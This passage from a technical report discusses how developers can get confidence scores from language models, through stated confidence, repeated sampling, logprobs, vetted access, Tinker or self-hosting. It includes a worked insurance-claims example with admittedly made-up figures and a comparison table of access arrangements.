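A cheap model's probabilities could help a developer decide which of a stronger model's answers to check only if the two models tended to fail on the same cases. In Sánchez's test, the correlation between different vendors' models was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 after corrections, so one model's uncertainty may be a weak guide to another's mistakes. Two models from the same vendor might be more alike.

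Access can also depend on the customer. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified, such as those in its Cyber Verification Program. Biomedical research organisations can also apply. A vendor could use similar checks to give logprobs to auditors, hospitals or insurers, but there is little public evidence of any programme that does. Such a programme would require contracts, monitoring and a way to appeal a refusal, and small developers might find the application too much work.

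Thinking Machines' Tinker, launched in October 2025, lets developers write a training program on their own computer and run the heavy calculations remotely on open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. Developers can choose sampling settings, get logprobs for text they supply, and download the parameters they have trained. Thinking Machines can offer this safely because anyone can download the original models, so the logprobs reveal no secrets. Tinker is therefore a convenient way to use open models, but it is weak evidence that a vendor could offer the same access to a closed one.

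Self-hosting an open-weight model gives a developer every logit and full control of the sampler. It also keeps confidential records in-house, and the model changes only when the developer changes it, so a correction fitted to its scores stays valid for longer. But the developer has to run the servers, add any safety filters and accept whatever the model does less well. Renting an open-weight model is easier but may not provide logprobs, since fewer than a quarter of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them.

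### One claims tool, three designs

An insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and wants a model to label each one "pay" or "investigate". A person can review a claim for $10 and is always right, while a wrong label costs $50 on average. Review is therefore worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 20%.

The insurer could start with GPT-6 Astra and ask it for a percentage. These are made-up results from a day of past claims:

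| Stated confidence | Claims | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| 90% | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| 85% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Only the last group is worth reviewing. Reviewing it costs $1,000 and leaves 38 mistakes, which cost $1,900. Some claims in the middle group probably deserve review too, but the tool can't identify them. If the reviewers have time for 150 claims, no cut-off gives them 150.

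With repeated sampling, the insurer runs Astra ten times on each claim and sends the claim to a person if any run's answer differs from the rest. This example assumes that past claims show the rate of differing answers to be a fair estimate of the chance of a mistake. The rule catches 99% of claims with a 40% chance of a mistake, but also sends 18% of those with only a 2% chance. Requiring at least two differing answers reduces that 18% to 1.6% and still catches 95% of the riskier claims. Either rule requires 10,000 calls a day instead of 1,000. Making 400 calls to determine which side of the 20% threshold a claim falls on would rarely be worthwhile, because near the threshold, reviewing the claim and not reviewing it cost about the same.

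The third design uses GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, which returns a label and its logprob in one call. After correcting the scores using past claims, the insurer can set the cut-off at exactly 20% or send the 150 most doubtful claims. But Luna may make more mistakes than Astra. In the first design, the 100 claims selected by Astra's stated confidence included 30 of its 68 mistakes, leaving 38. If Luna made 90 mistakes, its 100 most doubtful claims would have to include 52 of them to leave the same number. A more precise cut-off may therefore not make up for a weaker model, and the insurer would have to test both designs on past claims.

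### Comparing the designs

The table covers general-purpose models. "Proposal" means that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not announced the arrangement for their current models.

| Arrangement | What the developer gains | What leaks | What the vendor must maintain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A rough percentage from one call | Text only | Nothing extra | Available |
| Repeated sampling | The share of runs giving each answer | Text only | Nothing extra | Available |
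| Top 20 logprobs | Thresholds and rankings for a few labels | Number format, and some help with distillation | A cap on the list | Some OpenAI models |
| Rounded logprobs | Most thresholds, with coarser rankings | Nearly as much help with distillation | A rounding rule | Proposal |
| Noisy logprobs | Averages over many cases, but poor single decisions | Less as the noise grows | Detection of copiers and noise settings | Proposal |
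| Logprobs or logit bias, but not both at once | Either one in separate requests | The last layer, at about ten times the cost | A rule for rejecting requests | OpenAI had a similar rule for echo |
| Label probabilities | Precise thresholds for named labels | Little if rounded | A separate service | Proposal |
| Schema or grammar | Valid output without probabilities | The order of a few tokens | Software that blocks invalid tokens | Available, mostly for JSON |
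| Developer code on the server | Custom sampling without network delay | Whatever the code can send out | A sealed environment and output limits | Prototype for open-weight models |
| Logprobs on cheaper models only | Thresholds from a less capable model | Those models' probabilities | Different rules for each model | OpenAI |
| Vetted access | Up to every logit, for approved customers | The same data, but to known customers | Checks, contracts and monitoring | Exists for models, but apparently not for logprobs |
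| Tinker | Training, sampling and scoring on open-weight models | Nothing secret | Training servers | Available |
| Open-weight model | Every logit and full control | The whole model | Nothing after release | Available |
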